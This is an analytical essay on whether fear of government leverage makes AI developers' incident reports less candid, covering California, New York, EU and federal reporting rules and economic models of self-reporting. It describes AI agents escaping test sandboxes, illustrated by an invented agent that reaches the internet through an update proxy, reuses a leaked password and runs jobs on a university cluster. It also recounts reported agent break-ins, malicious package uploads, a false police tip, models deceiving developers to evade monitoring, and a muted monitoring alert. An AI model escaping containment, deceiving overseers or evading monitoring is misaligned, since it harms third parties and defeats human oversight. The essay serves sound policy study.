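# Fear of Government Leverage and the Candor of AI Safety Reports

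## What is a chilling effect on safety reporting?

In AI safety reports, developers tell governments, and sometimes the public, about dangerous things their AI systems have done or might do. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that California and the European Union already require these reports in serious cases, and that New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. No US federal law clearly requires them. The governments that receive these reports can also fine a developer, prosecute it, stop buying from it, or pass its report to another agency. A chilling effect on safety reporting is the loss of useful reports, or of useful content in them, because developers fear such consequences. The size of this loss is disputed, as is its importance compared with other causes of missing information, such as narrow legal definitions.

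### One incident, two reports

An invented case shows what can go missing. A developer is testing an unreleased coding agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, inside a sandbox, which is a test environment closed off from the internet. The agent gets out and runs programs on a university's machines. An engineer might write:

> On 3 March at 22:10 the agent reached the internet through the proxy server we use for software updates. It found a working password in a public code repository, logged in to a university cluster and ran jobs there for nine hours. Our monitor raised an alert within four minutes, but we had muted that alert in February because it kept going off for no reason. We learned of the intrusion on 15 March, when the university emailed us. An earlier version of the model tried the same proxy in January and failed, and nobody filed a report. We have lost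 the logs for six of the nine hours, so we cannot tell whether the agent copied any data.

A cautious lawyer might send this instead:

> In March, during pre-release testing, a research model generated limited unintended network activity involving a third party's system. On learning of the matter, the Company acted promptly to secure its test environment. The Company is in contact with the third party, has found no evidence that the model copied data, and has since strengthened its safeguards.

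The lawyer has told no lie, but the edited report omits the proxy, which is the detail another developer with the same setup could have acted on the same afternoon. It also omits the muted alert and the twelve days it took to discover the break-in. It leaves out the January attempt, a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) and the best sign that the escape was foreseeable. Readers would also understand "no evidence" differently if they knew that two thirds of the logs no longer exist.

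Most of the facts that help other engineers would also help an opponent of the company. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) pointed out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would value that record as much as a safety researcher would.

### Five ways candor fails

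Candor here means how fully and plainly a report states what happened, what the developer knew and what remains unknown. It can fail before the report is written if the company does not look for incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) states that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

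A company may also know about an incident and not report it. Criminologists call the offenses missing from official records the "dark figure" of crime, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI incidents. Its example is a dataset from the research group Transluce that moved the earliest known agent activity back from May to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. One known omission dates from May 2026, when OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some built to steal passwords. OpenAI did not report this to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, although it is unclear whether the law required it to.

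Late reports are easier to spot but harder to interpret. Fischer and Presta write that after OpenAI discovered an agent had breached an Australian health statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation, an explanation that does not involve fear. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer's dates, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October, so most of the delay occurred because Anthropic had not noticed the tip.

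The lawyer's version above is a minimal report, meaning one that meets the letter of a duty while conveying as little as possible. California's law, SB 53, may not require more. LawAI notes that for a qualifying incident, a developer must give the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation.

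The last failure is defensive over-reporting, which looks like too much candor. A company files many low-value reports so that nobody can blame it for a missing one, and the important report gets lost among them. This happens only when the agency cannot keep up, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists enough staff to review the reports as one of the conditions for a working system. Over-reporting is probably not yet a problem under the state AI laws, since no agent breakout so far has clearly met their definition of a reportable incident.

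### From free speech law to incident reports

The phrase "chilling effect" comes from American constitutional law. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces it to a 1951 law review article by Paul Freund and to Supreme Court cases of the following two decades. In the best known of these cases, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), Justice William Brennan worried that critics of officials would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than the law required, holding back even true statements because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying.

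*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) turned this worry into a theory that Penney describes as still the leading one. It assumes that speakers weigh risks. Courts make mistakes, so even a person who knows that a statement is lawful must allow for the chance that a judge will disagree, and for the expense of the case. The more uncertain the law and the heavier the penalty, the more lawful speech it makes sense to give up. The punishments Schauer lists include fines, prison, civil liability and the loss of a government benefit. The last matters for AI developers, which may fear losing a public contract more than being fined.

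Schauer also distinguished "benign deterrence", in which a law discourages what it was written to discourage, from the "invidious chilling" of activity that the law protects. Safety reporting needs a slightly wider definition because the law requires much of the activity at risk. Here, a chilling effect is the loss of useful reporting, including reporting the law requires, that results from fear of how the recipient or others may use it. Open Society Foundations' *The Concept of Chilling Effect* (2021) had already broadened the idea in this direction, covering companies as well as people and professional obligations as well as rights. It also counts informal consequences of state action, such as threats and smear campaigns, as well as formal proceedings.

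Penney considers the fear-of-punishment account "narrow and empirically weak". He thinks people who feel watched or threatened mostly conform, saying what they believe is expected, rather than go silent. Similarly, the law professor Helen Norton writes in an abstract on LexBlog that fearful speakers express themselves less, or differently. The lawyer's report, which is fluent and entirely conventional, is a fair example of such conformity. If Penney is right, lifting a penalty might not restore candor at a company where guarded writing has become normal.

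Two other things can be mistaken for a chilling effect. The first is concealment that would have happened anyway. A developer that hides a flaw to keep its customers will go on hiding it after the regulator promises immunity. The effect is a chill only if the company would have said more, or said it sooner, had the feared use of the report been impossible. The second is the deterrence that a law intends. A fine for careless testing should discourage careless testing, but it has a chilling effect when it discourages an engineer from describing a careless test. Deterrence and chilling are hard to tell apart in a count of reports, because the count falls both when careful testing leads to fewer incidents and when fear leads companies to report fewer of the incidents they have.

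The courts have not settled what counts as proof of a chilling effect. The *Texas Law Review* article *Chill* finds that the Supreme Court has never set out a test. In *Laird v. Tatum*, the Court ruled against protesters who said that army surveillance had inhibited them, calling a "subjective" chill insufficient. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, it struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state their major donors' names, although the state kept the names confidential. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority had required no evidence that anyone was actually deterred. Although a judge may be entitled to presume a chill in order to protect a right, someone designing a reporting system needs to know how large the effect is.

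### Whom a company may fear

The regulator is only the first reader of a report, and it can fine or investigate the developer. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Other developers will have noticed that OpenAI's report to the AI Office, which it may not have had to make, led to an investigation.

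Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, though the public cannot obtain them under California's public records law. Merken and Scarcella write that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company for misrepresenting the safety of its systems. The Justice Department could argue that a developer recklessly allowed its system to commit a crime.

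Fear of private lawsuits can also discourage reporting. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he had hoped companies would help fill this public catalog of AI harms. They mostly have not, and he blames tort law. A written record of harm may be open to discovery, the procedure by which litigants obtain each other's documents, so the firms best able to understand AI failures are the most reluctant to document them.

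Investors may sell shares on bad news, and the press may turn an incident into a scandal. According to Fischer and Presta, Google did not tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment nearly two months later. Rivals may learn trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that worry about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the difficulty of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

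State leverage is a government's power to extract concessions from a company or to harm it, by law or by discretion. Only the regulator that receives the report and other arms of the state have it. Plaintiffs don't, even though they rely on state courts, because no official decides whether they sue. Youn (2013) addressed a similar problem in free speech law, where the deterrent may be the government's own action or what private people do in response to a disclosure. The difference matters for remedies because a regulator's promise not to fine a company that reports leaves plaintiffs free to sue it, while a rule that keeps reports secret does little to reduce the leverage of the regulator, who has already read them.

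Most of the evidence does not separate these audiences. One document can reach all of them, and a regulator's finding may lead to a lawsuit and a fall in the share price within days, so a company that writes guardedly may not know which audience made it cautious. Lists of barriers to reporting have the same problem. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, lists fear of reputational damage and regulatory reprisals alongside low awareness and missing incentives. McGregor's argument strongly supports the view that fear reduces candor, but he describes fear of plaintiffs.

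### Three rival hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that fear makes people less candid. McGregor thinks fear of lawsuits has this effect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) takes the same view, arguing that companies and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings that could serve as evidence of negligence. It cites evidence from cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, extend the concern to government penalties. They reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found few reporting systems that served both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. A voluntary channel to a regulator, for example, would fail if the prospect of fines deterred its intended users. White House officials share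 the concern, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, holds a view close to this camp's. He said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that incident reporting could lead to litigation, and that sweeping mandates can "backfire" and yield little useful information. He did not claim to have seen companies stop sharing information.

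The opposite hypothesis is that fear compels disclosure, because companies that would prefer to say nothing report when silence might hurt them more. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI comes close to this position, saying that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and calling for mandatory ones. In the Bloomberg Government article, Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, makes a comparison with cybersecurity, where firms with no duty to announce a breach leave their customers to find out from the dark web. In the same article, Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, disputes Thierer's premise, arguing that a company that took part in safety monitoring and acted on what it learned can show a court evidence of due diligence. Her argument is weaker when the report records a muted alert and an ignored near miss. Fear can compel disclosure only if silence is also risky, which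 depends on how likely a victim, a journalist or an outside researcher is to find the incident first.

The third hypothesis is that fear matters less than what the rules define as reportable and what companies detect. LawAI makes the fullest case for it. Three of SB 53's four categories of "critical safety incident", the events developers must report, apply only after physical harm has occurred, and the EU duty depends on a definition of "serious incident" that legislators wrote for a different kind of product. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold, so even a company with no fear of reporting could have filed nothing.

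These hypotheses make different predictions. If fear suppresses candor, protecting reporters from punishment should produce fuller reports even if the legal definition of a reportable event stays the same. If fear compels disclosure, heavier penalties for failing to report should produce more reports. If reporting depends mostly on that definition and on what companies detect, neither change should have much effect until the law covers more events or companies monitor their systems better.

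They also overlap. Under Schauer's theory, an unclear definition increases fear, and a nervous company will choose the narrower reading. A company can also choose not to look. LawAI points out that under SB 53, a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risks of its internal models less thoroughly. LawAI therefore wants developers to have a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, to discourage willful blindness. GovAI proposes both wider definitions and a trial of safe harbors, which spare a reporter some penalty if it meets stated conditions.

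Fear may make a company more likely to file a report but less willing to say much in it. A study that counts reports would then find an improvement, and only a study of their content would find the chilling effect.

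## What must AI developers report, and how can governments use it?

How much a developer risks by reporting depends first on what the law requires it to report and what officials may do with the report. California, New York and the European Union impose narrow reporting duties, but their three laws do little to stop officials from using a developer's report against it. The US federal government has no comparable statute and has so far relied on a warning and a voluntary guide.

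### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" ones, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

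- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which determine how the model behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

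A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

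The hypothetical agent that ran jobs on a university's machines injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It found an open route and a working password, and it did not deceive its developer. The company could therefore have chosen not to send California any report, whether the engineer's account or the lawyer's.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. When people are in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A company that learns more later may file an amended report, but the reporting section does not require it to, so a first report that leaves out a cause nobody had yet found could remain the only one.

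Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no harm has occurred. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to see them.

The law also lets employees who manage these risks report certain concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority, and it bars their employer from retaliating. When a judge considers a temporary order against retaliation, the law requires the judge to weigh the "chilling effect" on other employees. It has no such provision for companies. Still, a developer that leaves information out of a report has to consider that employees who know about the omission could report it.

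### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* began as a broader bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now has the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

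New York ordinarily gives a developer 72 hours to report, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so a company that wants more time can argue that it only suspected one. New York's rule leaves less room for that argument, but a report written within three days will usually include less about causes.

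New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks and insurers, will run the system. It can write further rules, including on what developers must hand over after an incident, so the reporting requirements may grow. Large developers must also register to operate in the state. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

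### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to even one person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model's escape from its developer's control may not count if it harms nobody.

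The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories promise a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

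The Code also requires far more than California's "short and plain" statement. A signatory must describe the chain of events, the root cause, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as near misses. It must also record which of this information it lacks. In the invented case, the lawyer could hardly have omitted the muted alert, the January attempt and the lost logs from a report that followed the Code.

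### What officials may do with a report

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive it onward? | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | National authorities, under confidentiality rules |
| Can officials use it in enforcement? | Yes; the act has no restriction | Yes; the act has no restriction | Yes; the AI Office both receives reports and investigates |
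| Does it count as an admission? | The act has no clause on this | The act has no clause on this | No, according to the Code's preamble |
| What does a missing or misleading report cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot obtain one by filing a request. California's exemption covers reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, but the 24-hour warning may go to the police instead, and it would then need another exemption to stay confidential. Neither state's exemption creates a legal privilege, the right to withhold a document from courts and investigators, so a plaintiff who learns of a report can still ask for it in discovery.

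New York has more freedom than California to share reports. California officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing them, whereas New York's office "may consider" those risks. New York can also share the summaries of internal risk, which California's sharing clause does not mention. The New York State Senate also directs the office to consider sending reports to the attorney general, who brings penalty cases.

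Neither state act contains a use restriction, a rule limiting the purposes for which an authority may use a report. This matters because both laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Breaking that framework is itself a violation. If a framework promised that staff would watch every alert, an engineer who reported a muted alert would fulfill the reporting duty but also document a breach of the framework, which carries the same maximum fine as failing to report. The lawyer's version of the report would give the attorney general much less evidence of that breach.

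Congress took a different approach to cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The act generally bars governments from using information obtained solely through a company's report to regulate or punish that company, and it keeps the report itself out of evidence in court. These protections have not yet been tested. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the rule needed to put the reporting duty into effect was still pending in late September 2026, with key details uncertain.

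Since the state AI laws have no clause on admissions, the ordinary rules of evidence apply, and American courts generally let a party's own statements be used against it. A company can still argue that the facts it reported do not amount to fault, and New York's act expressly preserves its right to blame someone else for the harm. In the EU, the Code's preamble says signatories "recognise" that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies some reassurance about how the AI Office will read a report, but the preamble to a voluntary code does not bind a court, and the office can still investigate the reported facts.

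Both states also forbid developers to make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbid large developers to make one about whether they follow their own safety framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company has lost two thirds of its logs, reporting "no evidence that the model copied data" might well be misleading. But a break-in at a university cluster may not involve catastrophic risk, and the statement does not mention the framework. So for lesser incidents, guarded wording probably does not violate these acts unless it misleads readers about whether a large developer followed its framework. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company for an answer to a formal request for information that is merely incomplete.

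The penalty clauses in both states' acts apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the acts set no fine if they fail to.

### A federal warning without a clear legal basis

No federal statute covers AI incidents, so developers fall under general disclosure rules, as Merken and Scarcella explain. A publicly traded company, for instance, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. These rules usually wouldn't require a developer to report an alarming test result that harmed nobody.

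On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". It said that delayed notification, inadequate corrective action and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the announcement, which followed Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, noted that the task force described disclosure as a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

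It is hard to find a law that requires AI developers to report. Legal experts told Eastland (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*) that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The White House said the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The AI chief executives had signed an accord with President Trump in September, but he called it "morally binding".

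A threat can work without a statute if the people making it control contracts, licenses and investigations. This one makes silence riskier, but a full report is still no safer, because it could give officials evidence of inadequate corrective action, which the task force also says it will not tolerate. The statement set no threshold, and no deadline beyond "immediately". On Schauer's theory, such vagueness makes people more cautious, but a cautious company might either report quickly and say little or report everything. In November, the White House recommended more lenient treatment for companies that report, which suggests that officials saw the problem.

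Stan writes that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense and a vice chair of the task force, will build the system through which developers give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules). Developers would be reporting their failures through a channel designed by an official of the Defense Department, which is also a customer.

A week after the warning that disclosure was not voluntary, three agencies elsewhere in the administration published guidance that described notifying the government as voluntary. The agencies were NIST, the federal standards institute; the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department; and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The last three concern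 reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. The NSA (2026) "strongly" encouraged organizations to adopt the guidance.

The guidance defines incidents much more broadly than any of the three laws. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not they affect an outsider. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The invented escape would be a control incident, and the failed attempt in January would probably be a near miss.

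The gap between this definition and the state definitions could be large in practice. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer. Very few such escapes would count as critical safety incidents under California or New York law, so a developer's silence about an escape is poor evidence that it fears government leverage.

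States could still give the federal practices legal force. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for their own reporting rules if its standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose the substitute and then failed to meet it would break state law. The guidance also recommends that companies collect and keep evidence. Doing so would have preserved the missing logs in the invented case and given a court more records to demand.

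### How a report could hurt its author

Fines are the most visible danger and, in the United States, probably the least frightening. For a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. Several violations would cost more, but the total would still be small for a company of this size. The EU's maximum rises with turnover, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to 3%, or €1.5 billion.

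An investigation can burden a developer more than a fine because it requires staff time, legal fees and attention, and it can uncover things that the report left out. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and ultimately require providers to restrict or withdraw them. The AI Office's investigation of OpenAI is the best documented case of an AI developer's report leading to trouble with its regulator. The office objected that OpenAI had disclosed too little, so the case does not prove that candor is dangerous.

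Governments are also customers, and the harshest documented use of their buying power against an AI developer arose from a dispute over terms of use, not from a report. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The department had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

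Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing the government's position. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it heard that case.

This dispute was over contract terms, and nothing in the public record indicates that a safety filing played a part. It is therefore not evidence that the government punishes companies for reporting incidents. It does show that officials were willing to turn a disagreement over one department's contract into a government-wide ban, and that speaking publicly could lead to punishment. Developers also have reason to remember it because Michael, who is to build the new reporting system, led the Pentagon's side of the negotiations.

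Export controls give the government similar leverage with even less procedure, since the Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that it had received such a requirement for sales of its H20 chip to China. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. Safety reports had no role there either, but if a report describes how a model broke into a foreign network, an official could cite that as a reason to restrict the model's export.

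The Nvidia deal also shows how officials can use a decision they control to pressure a company on an unrelated matter. An agency holding an embarrassing report could offer to overlook it if the developer softened its contract terms or dropped a lawsuit. There is no documented case of this with an AI safety report, but that is weak reassurance because neither side would have much reason to write such a bargain down.

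Finally, a report can leak. Each agency that receives a copy adds people who might give it to the press and systems that hackers might break into. In 2024, CISA disclosed that hackers had broken into the online tool that chemical plants used to submit their security assessments, though the agency found no evidence that they had taken any data. An AI incident report may likewise describe a weakness that the developer has not finished fixing. A company that withholds those technical details from an agency may fear a leak rather than the agency's powers, and a promise of leniency would not remove that fear.

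## When does it pay to tell a regulator the truth?

Economists have studied this question since around 1980, usually with polluters, manufacturers or state-owned factories in mind. Their models assume that a company compares what it would lose by reporting with what it would lose by keeping quiet, then chooses the smaller loss. Real employees also feel guilty, panic or misjudge the odds, but the models are still useful because they show which changes in the law should make reports fuller and which should only increase their number.

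### The reporting inequality

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the basic condition under which a company gains by reporting its own harmful act. If the company reports itself, it pays a sanction r for certain. If it stays silent, the authority finds out with probability p and imposes a larger sanction, F. A company that cares only about its expected cost reports if r is no more than p × F.

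Kaplow and Shavell advise governments to set the penalty for a company that confesses (r) at or slightly below the chance of detection (p) times the penalty for silence (F). Companies that break the law then expect to pay about as much as before, so deterrence does not weaken, but the authority no longer has to investigate those that confess. If the chance of detection is 5% and the penalty for silence is $4 million, a company that confesses should pay no more than $200,000, a discount of at least 95%. Kaplow and Shavell thought that the discounts governments offer are often too small.

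In their model, r is the whole cost of reporting. Government leverage adds a second cost. Suppose a developer sees a 2% risk that its report will help an official extract a concession or inflict a loss worth $10 million. The expected cost is $200,000. Even if an honest report has no legal cost (r = 0), a developer with a 5% chance of being caught will report only if the penalty for silence exceeds $4 million. If the penalty is $1 million, the most that California can fine a developer for one violation, the chance of detection must exceed 20%.

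A safe harbor lowers r, the fine for an incident that a company reports, but r cannot fall below zero unless the government pays companies to report. So if a company's expected loss from government leverage is greater than p × F, the expected penalty for silence, the company does better by staying silent even with full immunity from fines. To make reporting the better choice, the government would have to reduce its leverage, detect more incidents, punish silence more heavily or offer a reward.

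Leverage also removes the certainty that Kaplow and Shavell saw as an advantage of confession. In their model, the confessor swaps a risk for a known penalty, but here confession is risky too. Suppose confessing carries a 2% chance of losing $10 million and staying silent carries a 5% chance of losing $4 million. The average loss is the same, but a cautious company would stay silent because the worst outcome of silence is milder.

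The calculation so far assumes that officials have leverage only over companies that report, but they may have more over companies they catch hiding an incident. If getting caught carried a 20% risk of the same $10 million loss, it would add an expected $2 million to the formal penalty. At a 5% chance of detection, a formal penalty of $2 million, rather than $4 million, would then be enough to make reporting worthwhile. Fear of the government can therefore push companies toward reporting if officials treat concealed incidents much more harshly than reported ones.

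The chance of detection also varies from fact to fact within one incident. In the invented case of the agent that broke into a university cluster, the university already knew about the intrusion, so the developer had little to gain by hiding it. Only the developer's staff knew about the muted alert and the failed attempt in January. A company that applied the inequality to each fact separately would report the intrusion and leave out the other two, as the lawyer did.

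Kaplow and Shavell gave three reasons why people who ought to report violations do not. The discount for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the risk of being caught, or not realize that they have broken a rule. And some know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. The last reason is a problem for regulators, who can set penalties according to the average chance of detection but cannot see which companies face a lower one.

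### Why a minimal report can be the cheapest choice

A developer can also send a minimal report. This gives officials less leverage than a full report would, because they learn less that they could use. But somebody may discover what the report left out, and the authority may then punish the omission. The figures below are invented and assume that an honest, complete report brings no fine.

| Choice | Expected cost of leverage | Expected penalty | Total |
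|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | None | 25% chance of $1 million = $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Minimal report | 0.5% chance of $10 million = $50,000 | 10% chance of $1 million = $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Full report | 2% chance of $10 million = $200,000 | None | $200,000 |

Given a choice between silence, a minimal report and a full report, this developer files the minimal one, though it would file a full report if silence were the only alternative. Doubling the penalty for silence would not change this, because that penalty doesn't affect the choice between a minimal report and a full one. The developer would choose the full report only if the expected penalty for the omission exceeded the $150,000 of leverage it avoids by writing less. With a $1 million penalty, the chance of exposure would have to rise above 15%.

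Under the California and New York laws, a company that describes a lesser incident in guarded terms often breaks no rule, so its expected penalty is close to zero. It is then better off filing a minimal report than a full one if doing so reduces the government's leverage over it at all. Leaving out details is riskier under the EU's Code of Practice because the Code lists what a report must contain.

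Kaplow and Shavell reached a similar result in a version of their model with many offenses of differing severity, where an offender can confess to a lesser one. Offenders will be honest only if confessing to a lesser offense saves them no more than the expected penalty for lying. They concluded that the authority should examine people who report nothing most often, those who confess to something minor less often, and those who confess to the worst offense never, since they have no worse offense to hide.

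By that logic, the AI Office was right to investigate OpenAI after judging its disclosure insufficient. But other developers can learn the intended lesson only if they can see that OpenAI was investigated because its report said too little. If they conclude that it was investigated because it reported at all, they will expect more harm from any report they make.

### What unverifiable words can convey

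A regulator often wants judgments that nobody outside the company can check, such as how close an incident came to disaster or how likely it is to happen again. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this kind of communication with a sender who knows something and sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. It shows that when the two want different things, the sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

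Their best known example quantifies this. Suppose the severity of an incident is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The regulator wants a response that matches the severity, while the developer wants one that is lower by b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it prefers.

Suppose b is 0.1 and the regulator takes exact numbers at face value. A developer with an incident of severity 0.5 will report it as 0.4. The regulator learns to add 0.1, so the developer subtracts more, and soon the numbers are meaningless. Broad categories can remain informative, because reporting an incident a whole category lower would produce a response too weak even for the developer.

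When b is 0.1, reports can distinguish only two categories of incident, divided at 0.7. The regulator responds to "severe" with 0.85 and to "not severe" with 0.35, the midpoint of each range. A developer whose incident is at 0.7 would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by using the wrong word. But developers describe incidents of 0.05 and 0.65 alike as "not severe".

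More generally, each category has to be wider than the next more severe one by 4b, so N categories fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. When b is 0.02, at most five fit, with the mildest covering 36% of the scale and the most severe 4%. When b is 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing from what the developer says.

Nobody can measure b for a real developer and agency, but the example explains why guarded language doesn't have to involve lying, and why an honest company has trouble escaping it. A developer that truthfully calls an incident trivial sounds like every other developer that wants the regulator to think so. Leverage makes this worse because it widens the gap between the response a developer wants and the response it expects.

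### Why silence should unravel, and why it often doesn't

Unlike opinions, logs, timestamps and test results are facts an outsider can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such facts to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom. In their models, a company can withhold information but cannot lie, yet it ends up withholding almost nothing.

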